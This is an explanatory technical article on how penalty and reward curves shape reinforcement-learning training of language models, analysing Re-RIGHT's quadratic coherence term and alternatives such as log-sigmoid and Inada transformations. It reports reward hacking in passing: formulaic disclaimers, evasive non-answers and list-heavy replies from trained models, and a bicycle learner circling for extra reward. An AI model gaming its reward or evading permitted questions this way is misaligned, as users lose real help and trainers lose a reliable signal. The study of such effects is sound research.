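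Other parts of Re-RIGHT also favour keeping the source's structure. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the number and structure of the sentences, and the meaning term compares the texts sentence by sentence. Signs of this remain even in the quadratic run. In the pigeon article, the source describes a harness to which a camera "could be attached". The A1 version keeps the passive, with a camera that "could be put" on the pigeon's chest, where a human writer would more likely say that the pigeon carried a small camera. A linear penalty may have made such phrasing worse.

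The two explanations predict different results for a linear run, compared with the quadratic run:

| Measure | If coherence was too cheap | If the penalty discouraged rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary coverage | Higher | Lower |
| Coherence according to the judges | Lower | Similar or higher |
| Similarity to the source | Lower | Higher |
| Naturalness according to readers who have not seen the source | Lower | Lower |

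Without scores from a linear run, the published data are not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. Both effects could also occur in the same run, for example if easy coherence did more damage at beginner levels and the judge's preference did more at advanced ones. A new test would be inexpensive by the field's standards, since the original setup used four graphics cards, three for training and one for the judge.

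### Language consistency, where simple terms worked

Linear terms do not always cause problems. DeepSeek-AI added the share of target-language words directly to its other rewards, so each percentage point of words in another language lowers the reward by 0.01. This was enough to keep language use stable in the test on a smaller model, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes the loss in coding performance as "slight", without giving a percentage.

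*Magistral* (2025) describes an even simpler rule that Mistral used for its first reasoning model. In early experiments without a language constraint, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral then added a fixed bonus of 0.1 if a classifier found that the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language, compared with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer. The final model rarely switched languages and performed as well on reasoning tasks. Other measures may also have helped, since Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six languages and instructed the model to use the language of the question.

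These terms probably worked because staying in one language reduces a model's accuracy only slightly, so even a small reward can move the policy to complete consistency, which is what the designers wanted. When all the rollouts for a problem are correct, the language term may also be one of the few parts of the reward that differs between them. Easy vocabulary and naturalness conflict much more directly, and neither extreme is acceptable, so the designer needs the policy to stop partway.

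Language consistency is also easier to measure. A score based on a word count or a language classifier does not fall when a text departs from a source, so the reward does not discourage good rewriting. But it gives no protection against bad writing that stays in one language.

### A larger weight instead of a new shape

If the linear penalty punished lost coherence too lightly, the obvious remedy is to raise its weight. In the volcano example, "The volcano opened" scores best at a coherence weight of 3, and the fully natural sentence scores best at a weight of 5. On the parabola through Re-RIGHT's scores, a weight of about 1.4 would give a linear run without a floor the same average coverage and coherence as the quadratic run. A new penalty shape may therefore have been unnecessary for reaching those averages.

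A larger coherence weight also penalises every departure from the source more heavily, including good ones. With a linear penalty that has no floor, copying the source would give a higher reward than the published policy's average scores once the weight exceeded about 2.3. If the original penalty had a floor and the problem was the judge's preference for the source, the remedy would be a smaller weight.

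The penalty must also have the same weight at every target level. The average English source text has a coverage of 81.9 per cent at C2 but only 20.2 per cent at A1, so the policy can gain far more from replacing words at A1. A weight high enough to protect the naturalness of A1 texts could leave the policy little incentive to simplify C2 texts. The researchers do not mention trying a linear penalty with a larger weight, perhaps because training was stable when coverage had a relatively high weight.

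Changing weights sometimes has little effect. Lu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with separate rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With GRPO, lowering the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 and raising the other two changed average accuracy only from 83.2 to 83.7 per cent. The clarity score, which came from a simple rule, rose from 0.962 to 0.970. These goals may have conflicted less than easy vocabulary and naturalness do.

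Weights can also change during training. Lu and colleagues observed that some scores level off early but continue to take up a share of each update. One of their methods shifts weight towards the objectives whose improvement would most help the rest. For all three starting points they tried, it produced better compromises than fixed weights. Their simpler method multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest version of the policy has extended the front. This factor does not change the relative weights of the scores, and standard GRPO cancels it when dividing by the group's standard deviation.

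Maura-Rivero and colleagues provide some evidence for changing the penalty's shape. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, then repeated the training with a curve applied to the harmlessness score. The curve doubled the slope for scores below zero and flattened it above. Excluding ties, a judge model rated the answers of the model trained with the curve more harmless in 75 per cent of comparisons and more helpful in 52 per cent.

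Removing the flattening made only a modest difference. Removing the doubled slope instead severely reduced helpfulness, because the model often avoided answering. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from giving more weight to bad scores. But the comparison model used equal weights, and the paper reports no linear run with a larger weight on harmlessness, so reweighting might have achieved some of the same gain.

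A fair test of penalty shape in Re-RIGHT would try several weights for each shape and compare the texts at equal coverage. Comparing a single linear run with a single quadratic run at matched weights would not be enough. If the quadratic texts still read better to people who had not seen the source, the difference would be due to the shape itself.

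## What the quadratic form does to the penalty

Without the copying deduction, Re-RIGHT's coherence reward is

f(c) = max(1 − (d / 0.4)², 0)

where d is the deficit, 1 − c. *Right at My Level* gives this formula but does not analyse it. The slopes, margins and stopping points worked out below follow from the formula and the published scores, and the researchers report none of them.

The earlier linear penalty was probably either the *raw score*, c itself, or the *floored line*, max(1 − d / 0.4, 0).

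| Coherence score | Raw score | Floored line | Quadratic | Slope of the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 3.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 5 just above, 0 below |

The quadratic deducts d² / 0.16, where d is the deficit, so its slope is 12.5d and grows in proportion to the deficit. The raw score has a slope of 1 everywhere, and the floored line has a slope of 2.5 down to the floor. The quadratic and the floored line have equal slopes at a deficit of 0.2, so the quadratic is gentler above a score of 0.8 and steeper below it. The quadratic and the raw score have equal slopes at a score of 0.92.

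The paper's two descriptions of the penalty are compatible if the floored line came before the quadratic. The quadratic deducts less than the floored line at every score between the floor and 1, but it concentrates the deduction on bad text. Under the floored line, each 0.1 fall in score above the floor lowers the reward by 0.25. Under the quadratic, a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.06 and a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers it by 0.44. The descriptions fit less well if the raw score came first, because the quadratic deducts less than the raw score only above 0.84. The published policy averaged 0.831, where the two deductions are almost equal.

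### A rising price for lost coherence

Coverage has a weight of 2, so making up for one lost point of coherence under the quadratic penalty takes 6.25d extra points of coverage. That is about 0.3 points at a coherence score of 0.95, 1.25 points at 0.8 and 1.9 points at 0.7. With the raw score, it is always 0.5 points.

The quadratic penalty gets steeper as coherence falls, so the policy can stop after replacing only some of the hard words. Suppose again that each point of coverage gained lowers coherence by 1.5 points. The policy then replaces every hard word under the raw score and none under the floored line. Under the quadratic, replacing words raises the reward until 1.5 × 12.5d equals 2, at a coherence score of about 0.89. If coherence falls by 2.5 points per point of coverage instead, the stopping point moves to 0.94, and if it falls by 1 point, to 0.84. A designer who misjudges the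 trade-off therefore gets a somewhat different compromise, whereas with a linear penalty the same mistake could lead the policy to replace all the hard words instead of none, or the reverse.

The quadratic penalty's slope also varies with the target level, unlike a linear penalty's. For English text, the slope is about 2.9 at the published policy's average coherence for A1 and 1.4 at its average for C2, so losing another point of coherence increases the penalty about twice as much for beginner-level (A1) text.

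On the parabola through Re-RIGHT's ablation scores, the best compromise is at a coherence of about 76 with the raw score, about 88 with the floored line, and about 86 with the quadratic. The quadratic's predicted coverage is 74. The quadratic run actually reached a coherence of 83.1 and a coverage of 76.0, but comparing these with the prediction is only a weak check, because the parabola was drawn to pass through that run's scores. Still, the results suggest that the quadratic would lead to more natural text than the raw score and, by the judges' ratings, slightly less natural text than the floored line.

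The volcano sentences show both the benefit and a limit:

| Rewrite | Coherence score | Total with floored line | Total with quadratic | Advantage with quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volcano erupted and left the town under ash. | 0.95 | 1.68 | 1.78 | −1.19 |
| The volcano opened and left the town under ash. | 0.85 | 1.83 | 2.06 | +1.23 |
| The mountain opened and left the town under ash. | 0.65 | 1.73 | 1.83 | −0.75 |
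| The mountain opened and left the town under old fire. | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | +0.71 |

The quadratic form moves the "volcano opened" sentence to the top, ahead of the nonsense about old fire. It also moves down "mountain opened", which had the highest total with the raw score. But the nonsense sentence still has a positive advantage because the penalty stops growing at the floor. The one fully natural sentence still has the lowest total.

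### Applying the three rewards to the published scores

A useful coherence reward should score Re-RIGHT's full-reward policy well above the policy trained without the coherence term, and above a perfect copy of the source. The table gives both margins, using average scores over the four languages.

| Coherence reward | Margin over the policy trained without coherence | Margin over copying the source |
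|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Floored line | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Quadratic | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Before coherence is added to the total, the policy trained without it is 0.24 ahead of the full-reward policy because of its extra coverage. The raw coherence score adds 0.831 for the full-reward policy and 0.546 for the other, a difference of 0.285, which is just enough to close the gap. The floored line and the quadratic both give the unnatural text zero, since 0.546 is below the floor. The full-reward policy gets 0.58 from the floored line and 0.82 from the quadratic.

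The quadratic penalty keeps nearly all of the raw score's margin over copying and makes the margin over unnatural text about 13 times as large. On these averages, no weight for either linear penalty gives margins as large as the quadratic's on both comparisons. For example, the raw score would need a weight of about 2.9 to match the quadratic's margin of 0.58 over unnatural text, but copying becomes the better option at a weight of about 2.3.

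This is the best quantitative case for the quadratic that the published data allow, but it has weaknesses. The full-reward policy was trained on the quadratic, so its scores are likely to suit that curve. Training with a linear penalty could have produced a different compromise that scored well above both alternatives under the linear reward. The scores also come from the evaluation judges, and the training judge may rate the same texts more harshly or leniently.

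The margins leave out the copying deduction for both trained policies. The deduction can be as large as 0.05, and it would probably be smaller for the policy trained without coherence, which keeps fewer difficult words. This difference alone could eliminate the raw score's margin over unnatural text, but it would have little effect on the quadratic's margin.

The calculation also applies each curve to average scores, whereas training applies it to each rollout. Calculating the quadratic separately for the six English levels and then averaging gives 0.80, compared with 0.82 from the overall English average, so differences between levels matter little. Differences between individual texts could matter much more, especially for the policy trained without coherence. If half its texts scored 0.70 and the other half 0.392, the average would still be 0.546, but the quadratic would give them an average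 reward of 0.22 instead of 0. The margin would then shrink from 0.58 to 0.36 with the quadratic, and from 0.34 to 0.21 with the floored line.

### Uneven quality

Above the floor, the quadratic lowers the reward of a policy whose quality varies. Let m be the average deficit and write each text's deficit as m + e, where the deviations e average zero. Squaring gives m² + 2me + e². The middle part averages zero, which leaves

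average of d² = m² + variance of d

The average deduction under the quadratic penalty therefore depends on both the average deficit and its spread. Suppose one policy always writes texts with a deficit of 0.15, while another writes half its texts with no deficit and half with a deficit of 0.3. Their average deficits are equal, so either linear penalty deducts the same amount from both on average. The quadratic penalty deducts an average of 0.14 from the first policy and 0.28 from the second.

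This preference suits language learners, but it applies only to differences between rollouts, not directly to unevenness within one. The judge gives a passage with nine good sentences and one bad one a single score, and the penalty depends only on that score.

The formula for the spread also fails once scores drop below the floor. In the earlier example, one policy always scores 0.80, while the other scores 0.90 nine times out of ten and produces gibberish that scores 0 the rest of the time. The quadratic with a floor gives the unreliable policy an average reward of 0.84 and the steady policy 0.75, a larger advantage than the unreliable policy has in average raw score. Without the floor, the quadratic would deduct 6.25 for each piece of gibberish and strongly favour the steady policy. The floor limits that deduction to 1, the same as for a text that scores 0.6.

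The quadratic penalty discourages uneven quality among acceptable texts, but because the deduction is capped, it can encourage unevenness among bad ones. For example, a policy that always scores 0.6 earns nothing, while one that alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 has the same average score but earns 0.375 on average.

### No signal below the floor

Re-RIGHT instructs its judge to use the full range from 0 to 100 and to reflect small differences with "1-point precision". The quadratic then discards much of that information by giving a coherence reward of zero to 61 of the 101 possible ratings, those from 0 to 60.

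If all eight rollouts for a prompt fall in that range, coherence has no effect on their ranking. The update then depends on meaning, coverage and the small copying deduction, so it resembles an update in the run without a coherence term. A rollout that scores 0.5 for coherence gets no more reward for it than one that scores 0.2. Training can still recover if some rollouts score above 0.6, because those get a higher reward than the rest, but the reward does not help the model find them.

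Re-RIGHT was unlikely to start in this region, since the untrained model averaged 88.7 for coherence. The risk is that the policy finds texts there that have a higher reward than natural ones. At the full-reward policy's average coherence of 0.831, the quadratic adds 0.82, so a policy would need 41 extra points of coverage to make up for losing the whole coherence reward. The policy trained without coherence gained only 12.6 points.

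The margin is thinner for English A1, where the published averages are 57.7 for coverage and 76.4 for coherence. That coherence score earns a reward of 0.65. A text made entirely of A1 words would gain 42.3 points of coverage, worth 0.85. If it kept its meaning score, it would earn more in total than the published policy's average, even if it read as nonsense. With the floored line, the same coherence score earns only 0.41, so the coverage gain would have less to offset.

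The published A1 scores show no sign of such a collapse. A text built only from the easiest words would probably lose some of its meaning score, and the policy may rarely have sampled one. But the quadratic penalty still depends on the other reward terms, or on the policy's initial behavior, to keep training out of the region where coherence adds nothing to the reward.

### Weak pressure near a perfect score

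At high scores, the quadratic gives the policy almost no incentive to improve the text further. Raising a score from 0.95 to 1.00 adds 0.016 to the reward, the same as a gain of 0.8 points of coverage. The same improvement adds 0.05 with the raw score and 0.125 with the floored line.

An experiment in robot control shows how such weak pressure can leave small errors in place. Engel and Babuška, in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control* (2014), trained a controller to swing a simulated robot arm from hanging down to a horizontal position and hold it there. The reward penalized distance from the target and speed. They compared penalties based on the square, the absolute value and the square root of each error, with 50 training runs for each.

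| Deduction based on | Average error left at the end | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.142 | Fastest early progress |
| Absolute value | 0.045 | Slower at first, similar time to settle |
| Square root | 0.249 | Unstable |

With the squared penalty, the arm quickly came close to the target and then stopped short of it. In a typical run, the large error in roughly the first ten of 100 time steps accounted for more than 90 per cent of the total deduction, compared with about 60 per cent for the absolute value. The deduction for the remaining error was too small to outweigh the deduction for speed. Engel and Babuška considered adjusting the weights but found it impossible to set them correctly in advance, and too low a weight on speed harmed learning. They recommended changing the penalty's shape instead.

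They fixed this by replacing a quadratic penalty with a linear one, the reverse of the change in Re-RIGHT. The two results do not conflict, because the tasks differ. The arm could reach its target exactly, and the researchers wanted it to, so the quadratic penalty was a poor choice because it barely penalized small errors. Re-RIGHT's policy has to give up some coherence score to gain coverage. The leftover error in the robot experiment mattered so little partly because the reward accumulates over time and counts later steps for less, whereas a text rollout gets one score at the end.

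In text simplification, weak pressure near the top may even help. Re-RIGHT's judge tends to give lower scores to rewrites that depart from the source. Because the quadratic is flat near the top, it penalizes small departures only lightly, which lets the policy rewrite more freely. It penalizes small slips in idiom just as lightly.

### Judge errors and the position of the floor

A judge may give two equally natural rollouts slightly different scores, and the slope of the reward determines how much their rewards differ. Suppose the judge's ratings can be off by 3 points in either direction. The quadratic reward then varies over a range of 0.04 for a text that deserves 0.95, and over a range of 0.26, equivalent to 13 points of coverage, for a text that deserves 0.65. For both texts, the range is 0.06 with the raw score and 0.15 with the floored line.

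The quadratic therefore reduces the effect of judge errors on good text and amplifies it on text just above the floor. At the published policy's average of 0.831, the quadratic's slope is 2.1, slightly lower than the floored line's 2.5 but about twice the raw score's. Most rollouts late in training may have been in this middle range, although the paper does not report the distribution of the training judge's scores.

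Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, analysed the same family of curves for a different task. They trained language models to predict from service alerts how long disruptions on New York's public transport would last. Their reward is

max(1 − (error / tolerance)^α, 0)

When α = 1, this is the floored line, and when α = 2, it is Re-RIGHT's quadratic, with a tolerance of 0.4. Raising α flattens the curve near a perfect answer and steepens it near the edge of the tolerance. As α grows without limit, the curve approaches a pass/fail reward that gives 1 for any answer inside the tolerance and 0 for the rest.

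The steepest slope of any such curve is α divided by the tolerance, which is 2.5 for the floored line and 5 for the quadratic. Fang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far small changes in the errors can move GRPO's advantages. That limit rises with the steepest slope and falls when the rewards within a group are more spread out. It describes the worst case, so quadratic rewards are not necessarily twice as noisy in practice.

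Their experiments provide evidence against the extreme of this family, the pass/fail reward, which was unstable and made predictions worse. The best model trained with partial credit, by contrast, improved accuracy to within five minutes by 35 per cent over the strongest baseline. This comparison provides little evidence about whether 2 is a better exponent than 1. Forecasts can also be checked against a recorded duration, while a coherence score is a judge's opinion.

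The position of the floor matters too, because it sets the strength of the penalty as well as its end point. If the distance from the floor to a perfect score is w, the quadratic deducts d² / w². Moving the floor changes the reward for every imperfect text:

| Floor | Reward at a score of 0.8 | Slope at a score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 4.4 |

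For texts above both floors, raising the floor from 0.6 to 0.7 has the same effect as multiplying the weight of the deduction by 1.78. With a linear penalty that also had a floor, the multiplier would be 1.33.

Re-RIGHT's floor follows the score bands in the judge's instructions, and judges may apply those bands differently. If another judge rated every text 5 points lower, the published policy's average would fall from 0.831 to 0.781. For the same texts, the coherence reward would fall from 0.82 to 0.70, and the reward curve's slope at the average would rise from 2.1 to 2.7. With the raw score as the reward, this uniform shift would not affect GRPO's advantages. Changing the judge under a quadratic reward therefore requires checking where typical texts fall on the curve.

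### The cubed similarity score

Sokova and colleagues make their meaning penalty stricter by cubing s, the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the source and the rewrite. The cubic curves in the opposite direction from Re-RIGHT's quadratic. Its slope, 3s², falls from 3 for a perfect match to about 1.1 at a similarity of 0.6.

The cube deducts more than the raw similarity at every value between 0 and 1. At a similarity of 0.8, for example, it deducts 0.49 instead of 0.2. Between 0.8 and 1.0, it behaves much like the raw similarity with a weight of about 2.4. It separates good rewrites from slightly worse ones, which the quadratic hardly does, but it provides less protection the more the meaning deteriorates.

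The cube also rewards uneven quality. A policy that always scores 0.85 for similarity earns 0.61. A policy that alternates between 1.0 and 0.7 has the same average similarity but earns an average of 0.67. With Re-RIGHT's quadratic, the steady policy would earn 0.86 and the uneven one 0.72.

The system's second reward depends on how close a rewrite is to the target difficulty level. In the first of the team's two training set-ups, a rewrite earns 1 at the target level, 0.5 if it is one level off and 0 otherwise. If the two rewards have equal weight, moving one level closer to the target makes up for a fall in similarity from 1.0 to 0.79. The policy was a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with three rollouts per prompt in the first set-up and four in the second.

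Despite the cubed score, the trained models made serious errors of meaning. One source text says that spiders use venom to stun or kill prey "rather than attacking humans". Sokova and colleagues found that three of the four rewrites from the trained models left out the part about humans. The fourth ambiguously said that venom helps spiders catch food "not by hurting humans". Another rewrite changed "only 25 of the known spider species" to 25 out of 100. The researchers also noted unjustified additions and occasional awkward phrasing, but found the texts generally easier to read than those of their other system, which replaced hard words one at a time using a word list and a language model.

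The team entered all three systems in a competition on rewriting English texts for levels A2 and B1. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for how well each system preserved the meaning of the source texts, as rated by a model trained for that purpose. The two reinforcement-learning systems scored 0.821 and 0.779, and the word-replacement system scored 0.979. The word-replacement system came 23rd out of 48 entries, and the other two came 29th and 33rd.

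Its high meaning score partly reflects how little it changed the text. For the A2 version of the spider text, it returned an exact copy of the source, and its typical error in difficulty was 1.15 levels, compared with 0.72 and 0.63 for the trained models. The gap in meaning scores therefore overstates the harm done by reinforcement learning, but readers still lose the omitted information.

These results cannot show whether the cube helped, because Sokova and colleagues report no run with the uncubed similarity. They acknowledge that they experimented little with reward design. The similarity score may be a bigger problem than the cube. If leaving out a clause lowers the similarity of a whole passage from 1.00 to 0.98, the cube increases the deduction from 0.02 to 0.06, which is still small compared with the 0.5 for reaching a closer level. The researchers suggest adjusting the weights and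 replacing the similarity score with one designed to detect changes in meaning.

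## Logarithmic, sigmoid and capped rewards

The best-tested alternatives to Re-RIGHT's quadratic reward curve use logarithms, sigmoids (S-shaped curves) or fixed limits. Most flatten as the score improves, as the quadratic does, but they differ from it and from each other in how they treat very bad text.

### What classical theory guarantees

Reward shaping originally meant only adding smaller rewards along the way to speed up learning when the main reward arrives rarely, not bending a reward curve. Designers do not want these added rewards to change what the learner finally does. In a well-known 1998 experiment, however, a learner on a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly.

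Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and rewards each step with a difference:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. Riding towards the goal earns reward and riding away loses it, so riding in a circle gains nothing. Over a whole attempt, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only the starting state's potential remains, which is the same for every policy. The extra reward therefore doesn't change which policy is best.

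The same cancellation happens with text. Suppose a scorer rates a half-written simplification after each sentence, rewards are not discounted, and the prompt has a potential of 0.8. One rollout has potentials of 0.9 and 0.5 after its two sentences and 0 at the end, so its extra rewards are 0.1, −0.4 and −0.5. A better rollout has potentials of 0.9, 0.95 and 0 at the same points, so its extra rewards are 0.1, 0.05 and −0.95. Both sets add up to −0.8. The extra rewards show where the first rollout went wrong, but they do not favor the better text overall.

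If the final potential were the judge's coherence score instead of zero, the totals would differ by exactly the difference in coherence. This is the same as adding an ordinary coherence reward, which changes which policy is best. Re-RIGHT's coherence term is a reward of this kind, whatever the shape of its curve. Under GRPO, a small coefficient may not keep such a term small, because normalisation can cancel the coefficient, as *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) explains.

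Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people sometimes overstate this result, since other forms can be safe in particular environments. The safety guarantee also covers only terms added to a task reward that remains the standard of success, not a learned reward that replaces the task reward, as in learning from human feedback.

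Re-RIGHT has no separate task reward whose best policy a theorem could preserve, because its weighted sum is the training's only definition of a good simplification. The researchers curved the coherence term to penalise low-quality rollouts more heavily, which can change which policy is best. Most hand-made reward terms are in a similar position. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, uses potential-based shaping only as a contrast to its own rewards, since even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour gets the most reward.

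Potential-based shaping has uses in language-model training. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a model that predicts at each token how much text remains, and proposes using these predictions as a potential. This would give the policy feedback during a rollout without rewarding answers for being short. The guarantee does not apply directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Bahrpeyma describes an extension that covers changing potentials, provided that each step uses the potential as it was when the learner left one state and as it was when the learner reached the next.

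Applying a curve to a reward has different effects depending on whether it is the only reward or one term of a sum. An increasing curve applied to a single reward never changes which of two texts scores higher, so the best text remains the best. *DecompRL* (2026), on training models to write code in modules, notes that a curve applied to success rates leaves the best policy for one problem unchanged but shifts effort between problems when the objective is an average over many. A curve that flattens at the top gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves.

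The same curve can reverse the order of two texts when it is applied to one term of a sum, as the quadratic did when it moved "The volcano opened" above "The mountain opened". Of the three transformations below, the log-sigmoid is applied to every term, the Inada transformation was applied to one of two terms in its main experiment, and Preference as Reward is applied to a single overall score.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

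Many rewards come from a model trained on pairs of answers that people have compared. It learns to give each answer a score r so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r of A − r of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 2.2 gives 90 per cent, a lead of 4.6 gives 99 per cent and a lead of 6.9 gives 99.9 per cent. The score therefore rises almost as much from 99 to 99.9 per cent, an improvement few readers would notice, as it does from 90 to 99 per cent.

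Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a different reward from these scores. They call an answer "good" if people would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt, and they reward the logarithm of the probability that it is good:

transformed reward = log σ(r − r of the reference)

Far below the reference, the curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope is 0.5 at the reference, and far above it the curve levels off at zero. Improving from four points below the reference to two points below adds 1.89 to the reward, while improving from two points above to four above adds only 0.11.

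The logarithm matters because of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises a reward minus a KL penalty multiplies each text's original probability by e raised to the reward divided by the penalty's coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, using the raw score as the reward makes an answer at 99.9 per cent about ten times as likely, relative to its original probability, as one at 99 per cent, while using the log-sigmoid makes it 1.01 times as likely.

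Logarithms also make the sum of the rewards meaningful, because adding the logarithms of several probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. That product is the probability that an answer is good in every respect, provided the judgements are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each of two properties with one that has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. The raw scores add up to the same total for both. The probability of being good on both properties is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 × 0.99, or about 0.45, for the second, so the transformed rewards favour the first by a factor of 1.8.

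They tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and trained a predictor to estimate the 85th percentile of those answers' scores.

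When policies were trained for one property at a time, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the raw score at every distance from the starting model, according to two evaluators. The scores of its answers were also more tightly clustered, with fewer very low or suspiciously high ones. The raw score encouraged formulaic writing. The policy trained for helpfulness wrote more of its answers as lists, and the one trained for harmlessness often told people to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist. The log-sigmoid substantially reduced both patterns.

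When training for both properties together, Wang and colleagues compared the sum of transformed rewards with weighted sums of the raw scores. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9, reported the best, and repeated the training with several strengths of KL penalty. The transformed sum still did better. The Inada experiment lacked this comparison, which is the best evidence here that a curve can achieve something that reweighting a linear sum cannot. However, the measure of success favoured the transformation, because an answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties, which is close to what the transformed sum rewards.

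Wang and colleagues also selected answers without any further training, by drawing up to 191 from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The transformed sum again did better. Because all these answers came from the starting model, they attribute this gain mainly to a better balance between the two properties. They attribute the larger gains late in reinforcement learning to less reward hacking.

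The log-sigmoid did not work without its reference. On the helpfulness task, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the raw score. The reward flattens before the answers are good if the reference is too low, and the curve is nearly straight if it is too high. The reference also replaces the weights, because lowering it for one property makes that term flatten sooner, so more of the training goes toward the other property.

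The derivation does not carry over to Re-RIGHT, because a coherence score from a judge's rating is not a preference score, but the shape and the warning about the reference still apply. A designer could also treat the coherence score c as a probability and reward log c. The slope of this reward is 1/c, so it would rise from 1.1 at a score of 0.9 to 5 at a score of 0.2. If the judge can return 0, the reward would need a minimum, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

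### The Inada transformation

The curve that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used comes from economics. The Inada conditions describe how much a person values each additional unit of a good such as bread. More is always better, but each further loaf adds less, until another loaf is worth almost nothing. For someone who is starving, the first piece is worth an enormous amount. In the version they chose, with a reward r and a threshold τ, the curve is

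- log(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ
- β × (r − τ) if r is at or below τ

They chose a threshold of 0 and a β of 2 after searching a small set of values. The slope is then 2 for every score below 0, drops to 1 just above it, and keeps falling, reaching 0.25 at a score of 3. The reward still has no upper limit. The curve follows the economic conditions only loosely at the bottom, where its slope stays at 2 instead of growing without limit.

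This curve applies to harmlessness, while helpfulness stays linear. Offsetting a harmlessness score of −2 then takes 4 points of helpfulness instead of 2, and raising harmlessness from 2 to 4 adds 0.51 to the total reward instead of 2. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on the plain sum of the two scores. Win rates exclude ties.

| Curve on harmlessness | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: ties | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: ties |
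|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper below, logarithm above | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Logarithm above only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Steeper below only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, and if each tie counts as half a win, the figure falls from 75 to 61 per cent.

In the second row, helpfulness collapsed because the model evaded questions. The formula does not explain this. Without the steeper part, the harmlessness curve has a slope of 1 below the threshold and less than 1 above it, so it never rewards harmlessness more strongly than the plain sum does. One would expect this to produce a less harmless model rather than an evasive one. The slope may have interacted with something else in training, such as the critic, or the result may reflect chance differences between training runs. Either way, the result is weak evidence for a general rule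 that bad scores need a steeper slope.

The sample answers bear more directly on naturalness. When asked how to check whether a surge protector still works, the model trained on the plain sum claimed not to understand, wrote "I hope this helps! :)" and added that it was not a doctor. When asked about food and culture, it repeated that it was a language model and ended with a medical disclaimer in capital letters. The model trained with the Inada curve discussed food and culture in ordinary sentences, though three in a row were about a "sense of belonging".

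Such disclaimers and catchphrases are reward hacking. A flattening curve should discourage them because each additional one adds less reward. However, removing the logarithm had only a modest effect, which suggests that flattening was not the main cause of the improvement. The experiment did not score naturalness separately, and the samples come from only a few prompts.

### Preference as Reward

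Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations in one set-up and proposed their own, Preference as Reward. It leaves out the logarithm:

transformed reward = σ(r − r of the reference)

The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to a reference answer from the starting model. By default, the researchers averaged over ten reference answers, but using one worked about as well.

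They propose that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then flatten. A sigmoid does both if it is centred on the starting model's answers, because the policy then begins at the steepest point. A gain of one point from there adds 0.23 to the reward, while a gain from three points to four adds only 0.03. Versions without centring did worse. A curve shifted to the right, which rose slowly and then flattened abruptly, gave lower win rates early in training and led to reward hacking later.

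The main argument for bounding rewards is that very large ones are hard for the critic to predict, and the critic's errors make updates to the policy erratic. Fu and colleagues prove that if the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1 / (1 − γ)². They trained with γ = 0.999, which makes this limit one million, so the theorem gives little support in practice. Their training curves are better evidence, because the critic's errors were smaller and steadier with the sigmoid.

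The second argument is that the reward model's predicted preference agreed well with an outside judge's up to about 80 per cent but poorly beyond that. A sigmoid reduces the incentive to go further only gradually. Its slope, which peaks at 0.25, is still 0.16 at 80 per cent and falls to about 0.05 at 95 per cent.

### Clipping and scaling compared with the sigmoid

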